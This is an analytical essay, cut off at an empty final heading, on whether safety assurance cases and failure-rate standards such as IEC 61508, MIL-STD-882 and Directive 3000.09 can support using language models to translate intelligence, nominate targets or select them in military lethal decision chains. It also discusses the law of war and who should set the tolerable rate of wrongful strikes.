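# Whether assurance cases can be written for generative models in lethal decision chains

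## Assurance cases, integrity levels and language models in targeting

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. If the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. Companies and armed forces write safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways and aircraft, often because regulators require one before they can operate. Militaries now use large language models, the programs behind chatbots, in the work that leads up to a strike. It is not at all clear that anyone could write a convincing safety case for that use.

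Britain did much to establish the method. The Nuclear Installations Act of 1965 set up a licensing regime that required safety cases. After explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, killing 167 people, Lord Cullen's public inquiry led to regulations that put the same duty on offshore operators. The reasoning was that whoever runs a dangerous activity understands it better than a regulator does, and so should make the argument for its safety. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, which guides the operators of British military aircraft, calls for a case that is "compelling, comprehensible and valid" for a given application in a given operating environment. Armed forces find the last condition demanding because, as the Authority points out, the conditions of military flying vary greatly with the task, while airlines fly in stable, well-understood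 conditions. A safety case can also be long and still worthless. Charles Haddon-Cave, who reviewed the 2006 loss of an RAF Nimrod in Afghanistan, wrote of "warehouses of inaccessible and impenetrable paper".

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

*Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a set of lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, uses a washing machine to explain what a hazard is. If someone opens the door while the drum is turning, the result can range from water on the floor to crushed fingers. The same example can show the parts of an assurance case. Suppose the maker fits an electric door lock and wants to argue that the machine is safe.

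The top claim might be that, in ordinary household use, nobody can touch the drum while it turns. Two smaller claims support it: the lock keeps the door shut whenever the drum is moving, and if the lock breaks, a switch stops the drum before a hand can reach it. The evidence is a laboratory record of 20,000 lock cycles without a failure, plus a set of stopping times (the numbers are invented). The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims, including the step that the door is the only way to reach the drum, which is the easiest one to leave unwritten.

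A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim itself, such as a customer's report that the door opened in mid-spin. An undermining defeater weakens the supporting evidence. For example, the test record loses much of its value if the laboratory tested only dry locks, because bathrooms are damp. An undercutting defeater shows that the inference fails. If the detergent drawer on this model opens onto the drum, a child can still lose a finger even if both of the smaller claims are true.

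The people responsible for the case can then refute each doubt with more evidence, or concede it and change the machine or the argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats the case as incomplete, and the top claim as unsupported, until they have either dismissed each potential defeater or openly accepted it as a residual doubt.

People who write a safety case want it to succeed, which is the main reason for them to look for objections to their own argument. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for stricter cases, treats the search for these objections, called defeaters, as a remedy for confirmation bias. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) develop the method further in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*. The mistakes it should catch are often simple. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) gives the example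 of someone who infers that a drone's battery is healthy because it has never had a fault.

Specialists have not settled how much confidence a finished case deserves. *CoDefeater* (2024) explains that in most assurance cases the smaller claims support the larger one without guaranteeing it. *Assurance 2.0* recommends that authors use deductive steps wherever they can, so that any remaining doubt sits in the evidence, where a reviewer can see it. In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein observe that there is no agreed way to state the degree of confidence, and propose that confidence should grow as reasons for doubt are eliminated. That is sensible, but it covers only the doubts somebody thought of. Putting a number on confidence does not fix the problem either. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate such measures to create an illusion of rigour, and recommends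 a written rationale for every defeater, especially those a team dismisses.

### Safety integrity levels

In many industries, the top claim of a safety case comes with a target failure rate. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, is the most general source of such targets. It was first published in 1998 and last revised in 2010. It defines four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, which grade how dependable a safety function must be. A level applies to a single function, such as keeping the door locked while the drum turns, and never to a whole machine.

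The measure for a function that rarely has to act is the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the function fails when needed. The risk reduction factor is the reciprocal of the PFD. Lundteigen gives the bands for PFD and for hourly failure rates; the risk reduction factors here are calculated from the PFD bands.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions in frequent or continuous use |
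|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

Her worked example has a PFD of 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 band. Such a function may fail once in 200 demands. If the dangerous situation arises once a year, then

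hazardous events per year = demands per year × PFD = 1 × 0.005,

or one accident in 200 years where there would otherwise have been one every year. Some industries refuse to use SIL 4 at all because they do not believe anyone can build and run a function that good. Railway signalling relies on it.

The per-demand column applies only where demands come less than once a year on average. All other systems are rated on the hourly scale, which is very strict for a busy system. A tool that produces 100 outputs an hour could make no more than one dangerous error in ten million outputs if it were to stay under the most lenient hourly limit, 10⁻⁵. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) makes a similar calculation for image recognition. At ten images a second, a classifier would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to reach even the lowest level used in aviation. The paper also compares classifiers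 with the less strict per-use bands. The best classifiers in 2020, which were wrong more than once in 100 images, reached only the lowest band.

Applying these levels to a language model takes care because they rate safety functions, which exist to stop accidents. A model that proposes targets is a source of errors that something else has to stop, so its error rate belongs on the "demands" side of the formula, and the PFD belongs to whoever or whatever checks its work. Suppose a model writes 1,000 target assessments a month and ten of them contain a material error, meaning one that could change whether, where or whom to strike. A reviewer who misses one error in ten lets one through every month on average, while a reviewer who misses one in a hundred lets one through about every ten months. With no reviewer, all ten go through each month.

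The standard's definition of failure also fits language models poorly. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* shows that the PFD in the standard is average unavailability, the share of time in which the function could not act if a demand came. This covers a lock with a burnt-out coil, but not a language model that returns a fluent, false answer, because the model is still available. PFD is therefore useful for a model only in a looser sense that also counts wrong answers, and the bands serve more as targets than as a certification anyone could obtain.

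### Random and systematic failure

The hourly and per-demand figures make most sense for hardware, such as relays that corrode and valves that stick. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will fail, but an engineer can test a few thousand, count the failures and calculate a rate. The IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure* entry, taken from a technical report on reliability modelling, defines a random failure as an unpredictable event whose rate may be predictable.

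Systematic failure comes from the design. It always happens under the right conditions, so recreating those conditions reproduces it, and repair without modification will usually not remove it. Software bugs are the standard example in the IADC Lexicon. A thousand copies of a faulty program all have the same fault, so testing them all reveals no more than testing one.

IEC 61508 classes every software failure as systematic, and the usual conclusion has been that software failure rates can't be measured. Instead, according to *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016), the safety integrity level (SIL) sets the rigour of the development process, and tables in the standards list the methods for each level. In the part of one table that Lundteigen reproduces, automated checking of the error-prone parts of a programming language is highly recommended at SIL 3 and SIL 4 but not at lower levels.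 A SIL 3 program is thus one developed with the rigour and methods set for SIL 3. Whether this makes it fail less than once in 1,000 demands depends on the link between process and product, which Lami (2014) reviewed in *On the efficacy of safety-related software standards* and found to be still an open research question.

The dispute over whether software reliability can be quantified long predates language models. The aviation standard DO-178C, which Lohn quotes, holds that the likelihood of a software error cannot be quantified in the way that random hardware failure can, and the US military's system safety standard takes a similar position. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods would need impractically large amounts of testing to establish the rates that life-critical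 software requires.

Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, thought the word "systematic" had misled people. He agreed that a program that fails once on a given input will fail on it every time, but argued that no one knows when the outside world will next produce that input, so a probability of failure is as meaningful for software as for a relay. Ashmore (2014), writing from Britain's defence research laboratory in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that failure rates can be measured at least sometimes, and that a developer who only follows the standard in those cases may miss chances to reduce risk.

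Littlewood seems right on the principle, and Butler and Finelli do not really contradict him, because they were concerned with much lower failure rates. The target for the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor was one failure in 1,000 demands, while the target for flight control was one in a billion hours. A tester might be able to demonstrate the first figure but could not demonstrate the second. Even the first holds only for the operational profile used in the tests, which is the mix and frequency of inputs. Littlewood notes that the same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another.

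Machine learning weakens the other support, the prescribed methods. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does not permit AI in safety functions, and Lundteigen gives the reasons. A trained system's specification is implicit in its training data, so reviewers have no document to check the system against. They also cannot read its code for faults as they would a conventional program's. Its workings are neither simple nor transparent, and it may behave unexpectedly in a safety system that must behave as specified. Many engineers raised some of the same objections to programmable controllers in safety systems in the 1980s, arguing that software was opaque and could hide faults for years, but the profession found ways to use them. The comparison is limited, because people wrote that software line by line and other people could read it. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report from the international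 standards bodies, does identify some routes for AI in safety functions, and work is under way to turn it into a formal standard.

### The lethal decision chain

The lethal decision chain, which militaries call the kill chain, is the sequence of steps from gathering information to using deadly force and assessing the result. American doctrine names six stages. Analysts *find* something that might be a target, perhaps in drone video or an intercepted phone call. They *fix* its position and work out what or who it is, then *track* it to keep this information current. In the *target* stage, commanders and their staff decide whether to strike and with what, which includes a legal review and an estimate of civilian harm. A person or a machine then *engages* the target. Finally, analysts *assess* the damage and use what they learn in the next round.

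Software has helped with the early stages of targeting since the 1970s. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) uses US Air Force colonel John Boyd's loop of observe, orient, decide and act to describe decision-support systems, software that informs or recommends while a person makes the decision. Such systems process raw intelligence in the first two steps and rank courses of action for the third. The paper's main complaint is that people argue about "military AI" as if it were one thing, when an objection to one system often doesn't apply to another. An assurance case also has to be specific, because it must name an application and a setting. Three functions matter most for language models.

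**(a) Translating and summarising intelligence.** The model translates intercepted calls, captured documents and field reports into English, or summarises them. Analysts can also query a database in plain language, a feature that Palantir, an American software company, advertises for its MetaConstellation platform. The output is text that a person reads.

**(b) Nominating or ranking targets.** The model proposes who or what to strike, or ranks candidates, usually with reasons. A person still approves each strike. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which uses Anthropic's model Claude, was helping US forces with targeting in Iran in March 2026, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Project Maven's older image-recognition software, which picks out vehicles and buildings in satellite pictures, is a different technology, and reports of "AI-assisted"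 strikes do not always specify which was used.

**(c) Selecting and engaging without approval.** Here the model is part of an autonomous weapon, which, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Boulanin (2025), in *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems*, describes how this might happen. A commander gives an order in ordinary speech, the model converts it into a plan that a machine can execute, and the weapon adapts the plan as the scene changes.

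An assurance case for function (a) or (b) can include human review as a safeguard, though its effectiveness is uncertain. With function (c), no person reviews the model's output before the weapon strikes, so any protection has to come from the model itself, from limits on where and when the weapon operates, or from a runtime monitor, a separate and simpler component that checks outputs during use and can block them.

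### How a language model goes wrong

A language model builds text out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the text so far. The surrounding program picks one, adds it to the text, and the process repeats. For example, a model summarising an intercepted call on a bad line might have written "The men will meet at the" and then give "bridge" a probability of 0.90 and "market" 0.06, with the rest spread over other words. If the program always picks the most likely token, it will write "bridge". But programs commonly pick at random in proportion to the probabilities, which makes the prose more natural, and then about one run in seventeen will produce "market".

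This is the main reason the same prompt can give different outputs. A setting called temperature controls how likely the draw is to pick less probable tokens, and at zero the program always takes the most probable one. Even then, outputs can differ, because servers process many requests together and the grouping changes the order in which the chips add numbers. The tiny rounding differences that result can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. After one different token, the rest of the text may also differ. An update to the model changes all the probabilities at once.

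No step in this procedure checks where the men are going to meet. Developers train models to prefer accurate answers and can supply the source documents with the question. Both help a good deal, but the output is still a probable text. Boulanin wrote in April 2025 that generative systems frequently produce incorrect answers and that evaluators lacked robust methods for estimating how likely an untrustworthy output was. An assurance case would need that estimate.

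Where does this leave the distinction between random and systematic failure? Somewhere awkward. Write q(x) for how often input x occurs in actual use, and p(x) for the chance that the system fails on it. The overall failure rate is the sum over all inputs:

failure rate = Σ q(x) · p(x)

Conventional software is deterministic in the sense Littlewood described, so p(x) is approximately 0 or 1. When a language model samples its output, p(x) can take any value in between. A failure on a particular run may look random, like a relay failure, but the probabilities come from the trained model and are the same in every copy.

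A model that always fails on 1 percent of inputs and a model that fails 1 percent of the time on every input both have a failure rate of 0.01. If each prompt is run three times and the majority answer is accepted, the second model goes wrong only if at least two runs fail, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003. The first model is still wrong 1 percent of the time, and its three matching answers make the error look better supported. An assessor cannot distinguish the two models from an average error rate alone, and a real model presumably has both kinds of error.

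Three kinds of error matter here. Fabrication is adding content with no basis in the source, omission is leaving out something important, and misattribution is attaching a true item to the wrong person, place or time. The examples in the table are invented.

| | Fabrication | Omission | Misattribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| **(a) Translating and summarising** | The summary mentions weapons in a house; no one on the call spoke of any | The summary drops a remark that a family has moved back in | One speaker's threat appears under the other speaker's name |
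| **(b) Nominating or ranking** | The stated reasons for a high rank include a sighting that never took place | A building goes on the list without the note that it houses a clinic | Two men share a name, and one man's phone records raise the other's rank |
| **(c) Selecting and engaging** | The model reports a hostile act that no sensor recorded | The plan leaves out the order to stay east of the river | The model gives a passing car the identity of one it tracked an hour earlier |

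Reviewers are much more likely to catch some kinds of error than others. An analyst who looks up the cited intercept can expose a fabrication within minutes, but can notice an omission only by reading the original, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Errors can also pass from one model to another. If a model misattributes a threat in a summary and another model ranks targets from that summary, the nomination will be well reasoned but wrong, and a reviewer who checks it against the same summary will find no discrepancy. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards together. It invalidates the simple multiplication of error rate by PFD, which assumes that the reviewer misses no more of these errors than of any others.

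Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that language models in weapons and decision support must meet the risk thresholds that already govern defence and other safety-critical systems, even though the technology is new. They reject average human performance as the standard because AI failures differ distinctly and unpredictably from human ones. A defender of these tools can fairly reply that tired analysts mistranslate too, and that a model that makes half as many mistakes as the old targeting cell saves lives whatever its SIL. But this assumes that the rest of the system copes equally well with both kinds of mistake. Lohn observes that industries have spent a century designing critical systems around fallible humans. Safeguards designed for human errors may not catch those made by a model.

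What failure rate would an assurance case have to claim for each of functions (a), (b) and (c), and could people gather evidence that supports this claim against its defeaters?

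## What failure rates weapon-safety rules and the law require

The main public weapon-safety rules in the United States and Britain set no maximum rate for strikes on the wrong target. They give figures, some extremely small, for other events, such as a bomb exploding in storage or a shell bursting in the gun barrel. Anyone writing an assurance case for a language model used in targeting would have to borrow one of those figures or justify a new one.

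### MIL-STD-882 and the one-in-a-million line

American weapon programmes grade hazards with MIL-STD-882, the Pentagon's standard for system safety. Edition E dates from 2012. *MIL-STD-882*, a catalogue entry from the standards seller Document Center, listed it as current in April 2024, with one change since 2012.

Engineers first rate the severity of a possible mishap as negligible, marginal, critical or catastrophic. One death or a loss of $10 million is enough to make it catastrophic. They then choose a probability level, and a matrix combines severity and probability into a level of risk. The matrix gives these results for a fatal mishap.

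| Probability level | Meaning | Example figure, over the life of one item | Risk if someone could die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Likely to happen often | 0.1 or more | High |
| Probable | Likely to happen several times | 0.01 to 0.1 | High |
| Occasional | Likely to happen at some point | 0.001 to 0.01 | High |
| Remote | Unlikely but possible | 0.000001 to 0.001 | Serious |
| Improbable | So unlikely that it may never happen | Below 0.000001 | Medium |

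The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* added a sixth level, "Eliminated", for hazards that designers have removed. Its figures are examples in an appendix, so a programme can set its own, and the standard doesn't forbid any level of risk. In effect, it determines how senior the person accepting the risk must be. A programme manager can accept a medium risk, a programme executive officer a serious one, and the service's acquisition executive a high one.

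The last line of the table is a convention that nobody derived from what the public will tolerate. According to a 2005 briefing at a conference of NDIA, an association of American defence firms, a committee chose the numbers. It had too few levels to go down by a factor of ten each time, so it jumped from one in 1,000 to one in a million. The second figure came from the munitions field, where it had seemed "unapproachable".

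The briefing also explains that in edition D, the one before the current edition, the figures applied to an individual item and not to a whole fleet. That makes sense for missiles, but a language model on a server that an entire command shares is presumably a single item too. Suppose it writes 1,000 target assessments a month for five years, or 60,000 in all. To keep the lifetime chance of one wrongful death below one in a million, the chance per assessment would have to be below

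0.000001 ÷ 60,000 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹,

or about one in 60 billion. Even to stay within the "remote" band, it could be no more than about one in 60 million, against the one in 1,000 asked of the Sizewell B software.

MIL-STD-882E does not use this arithmetic for software. Engineers instead put each software function into one of five control categories, according to how much authority it has over something dangerous. The category and the severity of the possible harm together give a criticality index, which determines how much analysis and testing the developers must do (the "level of rigour"). The table shows the result where the worst outcome is a death.

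| Software control category | What the software does | Criticality index | Level of rigour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, with no chance for anyone or anything to step in | 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls it, but an independent mechanism has time to step in; or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | The same |
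| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, behind several independent safeguards | 2 | The same, without the code analysis |
| 4. Influential | Gives an operator information for a decision, but avoiding a mishap does not depend on it | 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls nor informs anything dangerous | 5 | None |

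A model that selects and engages targets without approval, function (c), belongs in category 1. A runtime monitor with time to block the weapon might move it to category 2, but the developer would have to do the same work. Nominating targets, function (b), fits category 3 only if several independent safeguards stand between the nomination and the strike. An officer who approves a nomination after reading the model's reasons is hardly independent of the model, so category 2 seems more accurate. Translation, function (a), seems to fit category 4 unless a later step relies on the summary alone. Developers have an incentive to choose the higher-numbered category because it requires less work.

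The code analysis that MIL-STD-882 requires in the top two categories poses the same difficulty for trained models as IEC 61508 does. If a team does not complete the required work at criticality index 1, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high, and a senior official may then accept that risk. A language model would probably pass through MIL-STD-882 this way, without anyone having to state a failure rate.

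### Fuzes and nuclear warheads

Rules for particular kinds of munition set firm limits. MIL-STD-1316 covers the safety of fuzes, the devices that set off the explosive. The nuclear figures come from criteria that Carl Walske, a Pentagon official responsible for atomic weapons, set in 1968, and from a separate rule that American designers call one-point safety.

| Weapon | Event | Highest permitted probability |
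|---|---|---|
| Fuze | Arms or fires before anyone starts the arming sequence | 1 in a million |
| Fuze of a gun-launched shell | Fires inside the barrel | 1 in a million |
| Fuze | Arms before reaching a safe distance from the people who launched it | 1 in 1,000 |
| Nuclear warhead | Detonates by accident in normal storage and handling | 1 in a billion over the weapon's life |
| Nuclear warhead | Detonates because of a fire, crash or similar accident | 1 in a million per accident |
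| Nuclear warhead | Gives a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT when its explosive goes off at a single point | 1 in a million |

Designers cannot test a billion warheads, so they support claims of one-in-a-billion failure rates with physics and independent barriers. A fuze needs at least two separate locks, which must respond to different physical conditions, such as the shock of launch and the spin of a shell in flight. In a modern warhead, "strong links" block electrical energy from reaching the detonators, and "weak links" fail early in a fire, disabling the weapon before the strong links fail. An engineer can explain why each barrier holds and then multiply their failure probabilities with some confidence. There is no comparable explanation of why a language model will not misattribute a threat.

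All six limits also concern weapons that go off unintentionally. A munition's safe state is doing nothing, and these rules require it to stay in that state until someone decides otherwise. The limits for fuzes apply only until the shell is a safe distance from the side that fired it, and they don't cover who is standing where it lands.

### British rules

Defence Standard 00-56, Britain's equivalent of MIL-STD-882, makes the contractor responsible for a safety case. Since 2004 it has set goals and left most of the methods to the contractor. The main goal is that risk should be tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The standard gives no fixed failure rate, and a rate that was acceptable last year may no longer be acceptable once a cheap improvement becomes available.

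Other fields have figures for "tolerable" risk. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace regulator, sets the limit at an annual risk of death of one in 1,000 for workers and one in 10,000 for members of the public on whom others impose a risk. It developed these limits for factories, railways and power stations. A family living near a foreign target also bears a risk that others impose, but the regulator did not have such families in mind when it set the public limit.

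The Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. It is broader than the American weapons rules because it covers AI across British defence, including tools for translating intercepts. It requires senior officers to take responsibility for AI in their part of the organisation, and teams to assess and manage risk throughout a system's life. It does not set a failure rate either, so a British team would have to propose one and persuade someone that it was tolerable.

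### Directive 3000.09

The closest American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its stated purpose is to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". It requires realistic testing against adversaries who adapt, and further testing after changes. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, although the Deputy Secretary can waive this in cases of urgent military need.

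DoD Directive 3000.09 calls for a reliability threshold but contains no numerical failure rate. It gives the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering the task of overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. According to its glossary, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives", and does not mean never engaging targets. That is reasonable in a rule for weapons, but the directive does not define what level is acceptable.

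The Directive applies only to weapon systems. It covers a language model that ranks targets for an operator inside a missile's control software, as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, but does not require the senior review. It probably does not cover the same model doing the same job on a laptop in a command centre, and most current uses of language models, in functions (a) and (b), are of this second kind. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* finds it unclear where AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders would fall. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends treating the AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. That change would help an assurance case, because the errors that matter here arise well before a weapon is launched.

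The text may change soon. On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary 90 days to issue an update, with a review every year after that. That deadline passed in early September, and the latest public text still appears to be the one from January 2023. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary to object to any revision that speeds up fielding by shortening testing. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the earlier policy, was less worried. He told Breaking Defense, a trade publication, that there was "a lot more continuity here than change" in the memorandum.

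### Bills before Congress

On June 10, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence authorisation act that would codify the Directive's review process and specify criteria for testing. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the draft would also require that operators be able to supervise and stop a system, and that the system keep records of its target selection data and logic. The Pentagon's operational testing office, which faces deep cuts, would have to ensure that systems work as anticipated in realistic conditions. Liang mentions no numerical failure rate.

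The most useful provision for an assurance case may be a repository of incidents, covering failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Civil aviation learned a great deal from such records. In targeting, a near miss might be an analyst catching a fabricated sighting an hour before the strike, and records of such events would help show how often a model errs and how often people notice.

The House version is less detailed, instructing the Pentagon to update its own policy and leaving it more discretion. The full House passed its bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In the Senate, a vote to begin debate failed on July 14, with 50 in favour and 46 against (LegiScan, 2026, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*). Congress was still weighing the bill's contents on December 3 (The Washington Sun, December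 2026, *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*), so the new testing provisions are still proposals as of early December 2026.

The previous year's act, which is law, requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a separate bill from October 2026 that would apply to AI contractors with deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to report security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours, and material vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days. These reports would help an assessor judge whether a model had changed or someone had tampered with it. That is separate from how often the model mistakes one man for another, which a company without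 access to classified operations may not know.

### When the weapon works

On May 7, 1999, an American B-2 bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with precision-guided bombs and killed three people. The planners had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but had the wrong address for it. The fuzes, guidance and aircraft worked as intended, so a strike like this could meet every limit in the table of fuzes and warheads.

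A language model can cause the same kind of accident. If it gives the wrong street when translating a call, and a planner turns that street into coordinates, a missile with an excellent safety record can hit the wrong place without malfunctioning.

MIL-STD-882E can be read broadly enough to cover this, because it defines a mishap as an event that causes unintentional death or injury, among other harms. Directive 3000.09 comes closer, since its list of causes of failure includes human error, decoys and faulty interaction between people and machines. But it defines an unintended engagement as one that hits people or things which the commander or operator "did not intend to be the targets". That wording allows two readings. The first is that the commander intended to hit the house, because it was on the target list and the commander approved it. The second is that the commander intended to hit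 a militant, and there was no militant. On the first reading, the worst kind of model error is not a failure.

An assurance case therefore needs a hazard that does not depend on anyone's intention, such as *wrongful engagement caused by a model's output*. An engagement is wrongful if the person or object was not a lawful target, or if the civilian harm exceeded what the law allows, whatever the staff believed at the time. The staff may still have acted lawfully, because the law judges them on what they knew. The output caused the engagement if the strike would not have happened, or would have happened differently, without a material error in the output. This includes omissions, such as a missing note that a building houses a clinic, but not human errors, such as a pilot misreading a correct map.

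When the hazard is stated this way, test records for the missile are no longer evidence that it is rare. The author also has to choose a denominator for the failure rate. Suppose there are 1,000 nominations in a month, staff approve 50, and one of the resulting strikes is wrongful. The rate is one in 1,000 per nomination, one in 50 per strike, and one a month for the people who live there. A vendor will presumably quote the first because it sounds the lowest.

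### When holding fire also kills

Most safety functions can bring a system to a safe state, such as by shutting down a reactor or stopping a train. For a planned strike on a building, the equivalent is to wait. Delaying the strike to check the target again usually does little harm, although a rocket launcher that is moved in the meantime may later be used to kill someone.

Air defence has no such safe option, because holding fire can also kill. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado for a missile and shot it down, killing both crew. In February 1991 a timing error in another Patriot's software made its radar search the wrong part of the sky, and it failed to engage a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran. A monitor that blocked every doubtful shot would have helped the Tornado, but it would also cause more failures to intercept, like the one at Dhahran.

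Let *p* be the probability that a contact is hostile, *H* the number of people who will die if it is hostile and the crew holds fire, and *F* the number who will die if it is friendly or civilian and the crew shoots. Firing leads to fewer expected deaths when

p × H > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F ÷ (F + H).

If a contact might be either an airliner with 200 people aboard or a missile that would kill 20, the crew should be at least 91 percent sure it is a missile before firing. If it might be either a friendly jet with a crew of two or a missile about to hit a ship with 300 sailors, the threshold is below 1 percent. The law does not reduce to comparing expected deaths, and no crew has time to do the calculation, but the comparison shows why a single error rate cannot describe an acceptable air-defence system. The assurance case needs one claim about wrongful engagements and another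 about missed threats, because any safeguard that reduces wrongful engagements by withholding fire increases missed threats.

Directive 3000.09 exempts autonomous weapons from senior review if they defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attack, an operator supervises them, and they target objects rather than people.

### What the law of targeting requires

The law of war applies even when a strike goes exactly as planned. The three rules that matter most are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977). The United States never ratified the Protocol but accepts the basic rules as binding customary law.

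*Distinction* requires attackers to direct force only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. *Proportionality* prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule on *precautions* requires planners to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one.

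These legal rules set no error rate. "Expected", "anticipates" and "feasible" refer to what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. The law judges each attack individually, rather than by the averages used in an assurance case. A commander who took every feasible precaution and still hit the wrong house has probably not broken the law, while one who ignored an obvious warning may have broken it even if the tool is right 999 times in 1,000.

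A tool can have a low error rate and still probably be wrong about a particular person it flags. Suppose software screens 100,000 people, of whom 100 are fighters. It correctly flags 90 of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else, which is 999 people. Only about 8 percent of the 1,089 people on its list are fighters, so a commander who treated the list as "99 percent accurate" would be attacking civilians about eleven times out of twelve.

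The amount of doubt the law tolerates is disputed. Under the Protocol, an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian must presume that they are. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual denied that this presumption was customary law until July 2023, when a revision told commanders to presume protection unless the available information indicates a military objective. Neither text sets a numerical confidence threshold for an attack, such as 60 or 95 percent.

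Error rates still matter in legal reasoning. A commander who knows that a tool confuses people with similar names can feasibly check names another way, and will find it hard to explain why nobody did. If the military has never measured the tool's errors, the commander cannot know what to check. Measuring errors would therefore help commanders meet their legal duty, but that duty does not imply a target error rate.

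### Who decides how safe is safe enough

Officials have occasionally named an acceptable error rate. In 2023 Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that for some uses of language models he needed "five nines", or 99.999 percent correctness. His example was a model that gives a wrong instruction for connecting two parts, which then blow up. Five nines is one error in 100,000, so a tool that writes 1,000 assessments a month would make one error about every eight years. A senior official thought this standard reasonable when the Pentagon began experimenting with these models, but it was never a requirement. Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up that year to study generative AI, ended with the creation of a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation", and Khlaaf and Myers West fault it for evaluating general capabilities instead of applying established military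 safety practice.

Their larger complaint is about who chooses the number. They cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr separated the scientific question of how large a risk is from the public question of how much risk people will accept. On this view, the technologist's job in a democracy is only to measure the risk. Elected representatives and regulators, with expert advice, then set the threshold for acceptable risk, and engineers write a safety case after that to show that a system meets it. A developer who picks the threshold while writing the case is setting the standard for judging their own system.

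For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people and a design target of one per 100 million. Starr also distinguished a societal scale, which measures total harm, from an individual scale, on which one person disabled for a year is worse than 365 people disabled for a day each. The distinction would matter for a translation model that does well on average but badly on one valley's dialect, because the total number of errors could be low while the people of that valley bore most of them.

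This seems right as a description of the proper order of work, and the public rules have the gap it predicts. Directive 3000.09 calls for thresholds but supplies none. The word "public" is a problem for the argument, however. Starr's citizens would live near the reactor and also use its electricity, so they could weigh the risk against the benefit. Civilians near a target can't vote in the attacker's country and usually don't benefit. A legislature that sets a tolerance for wrongful strikes is mostly deciding what other people must put up with. Those people come closest to having a say through the law of war, which their governments helped to write, but it sets no numerical tolerance. Public deliberation would still be better than a choice by a vendor or a classified committee, but it would not provide the consent Starr had in mind.

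### The human staff as a yardstick

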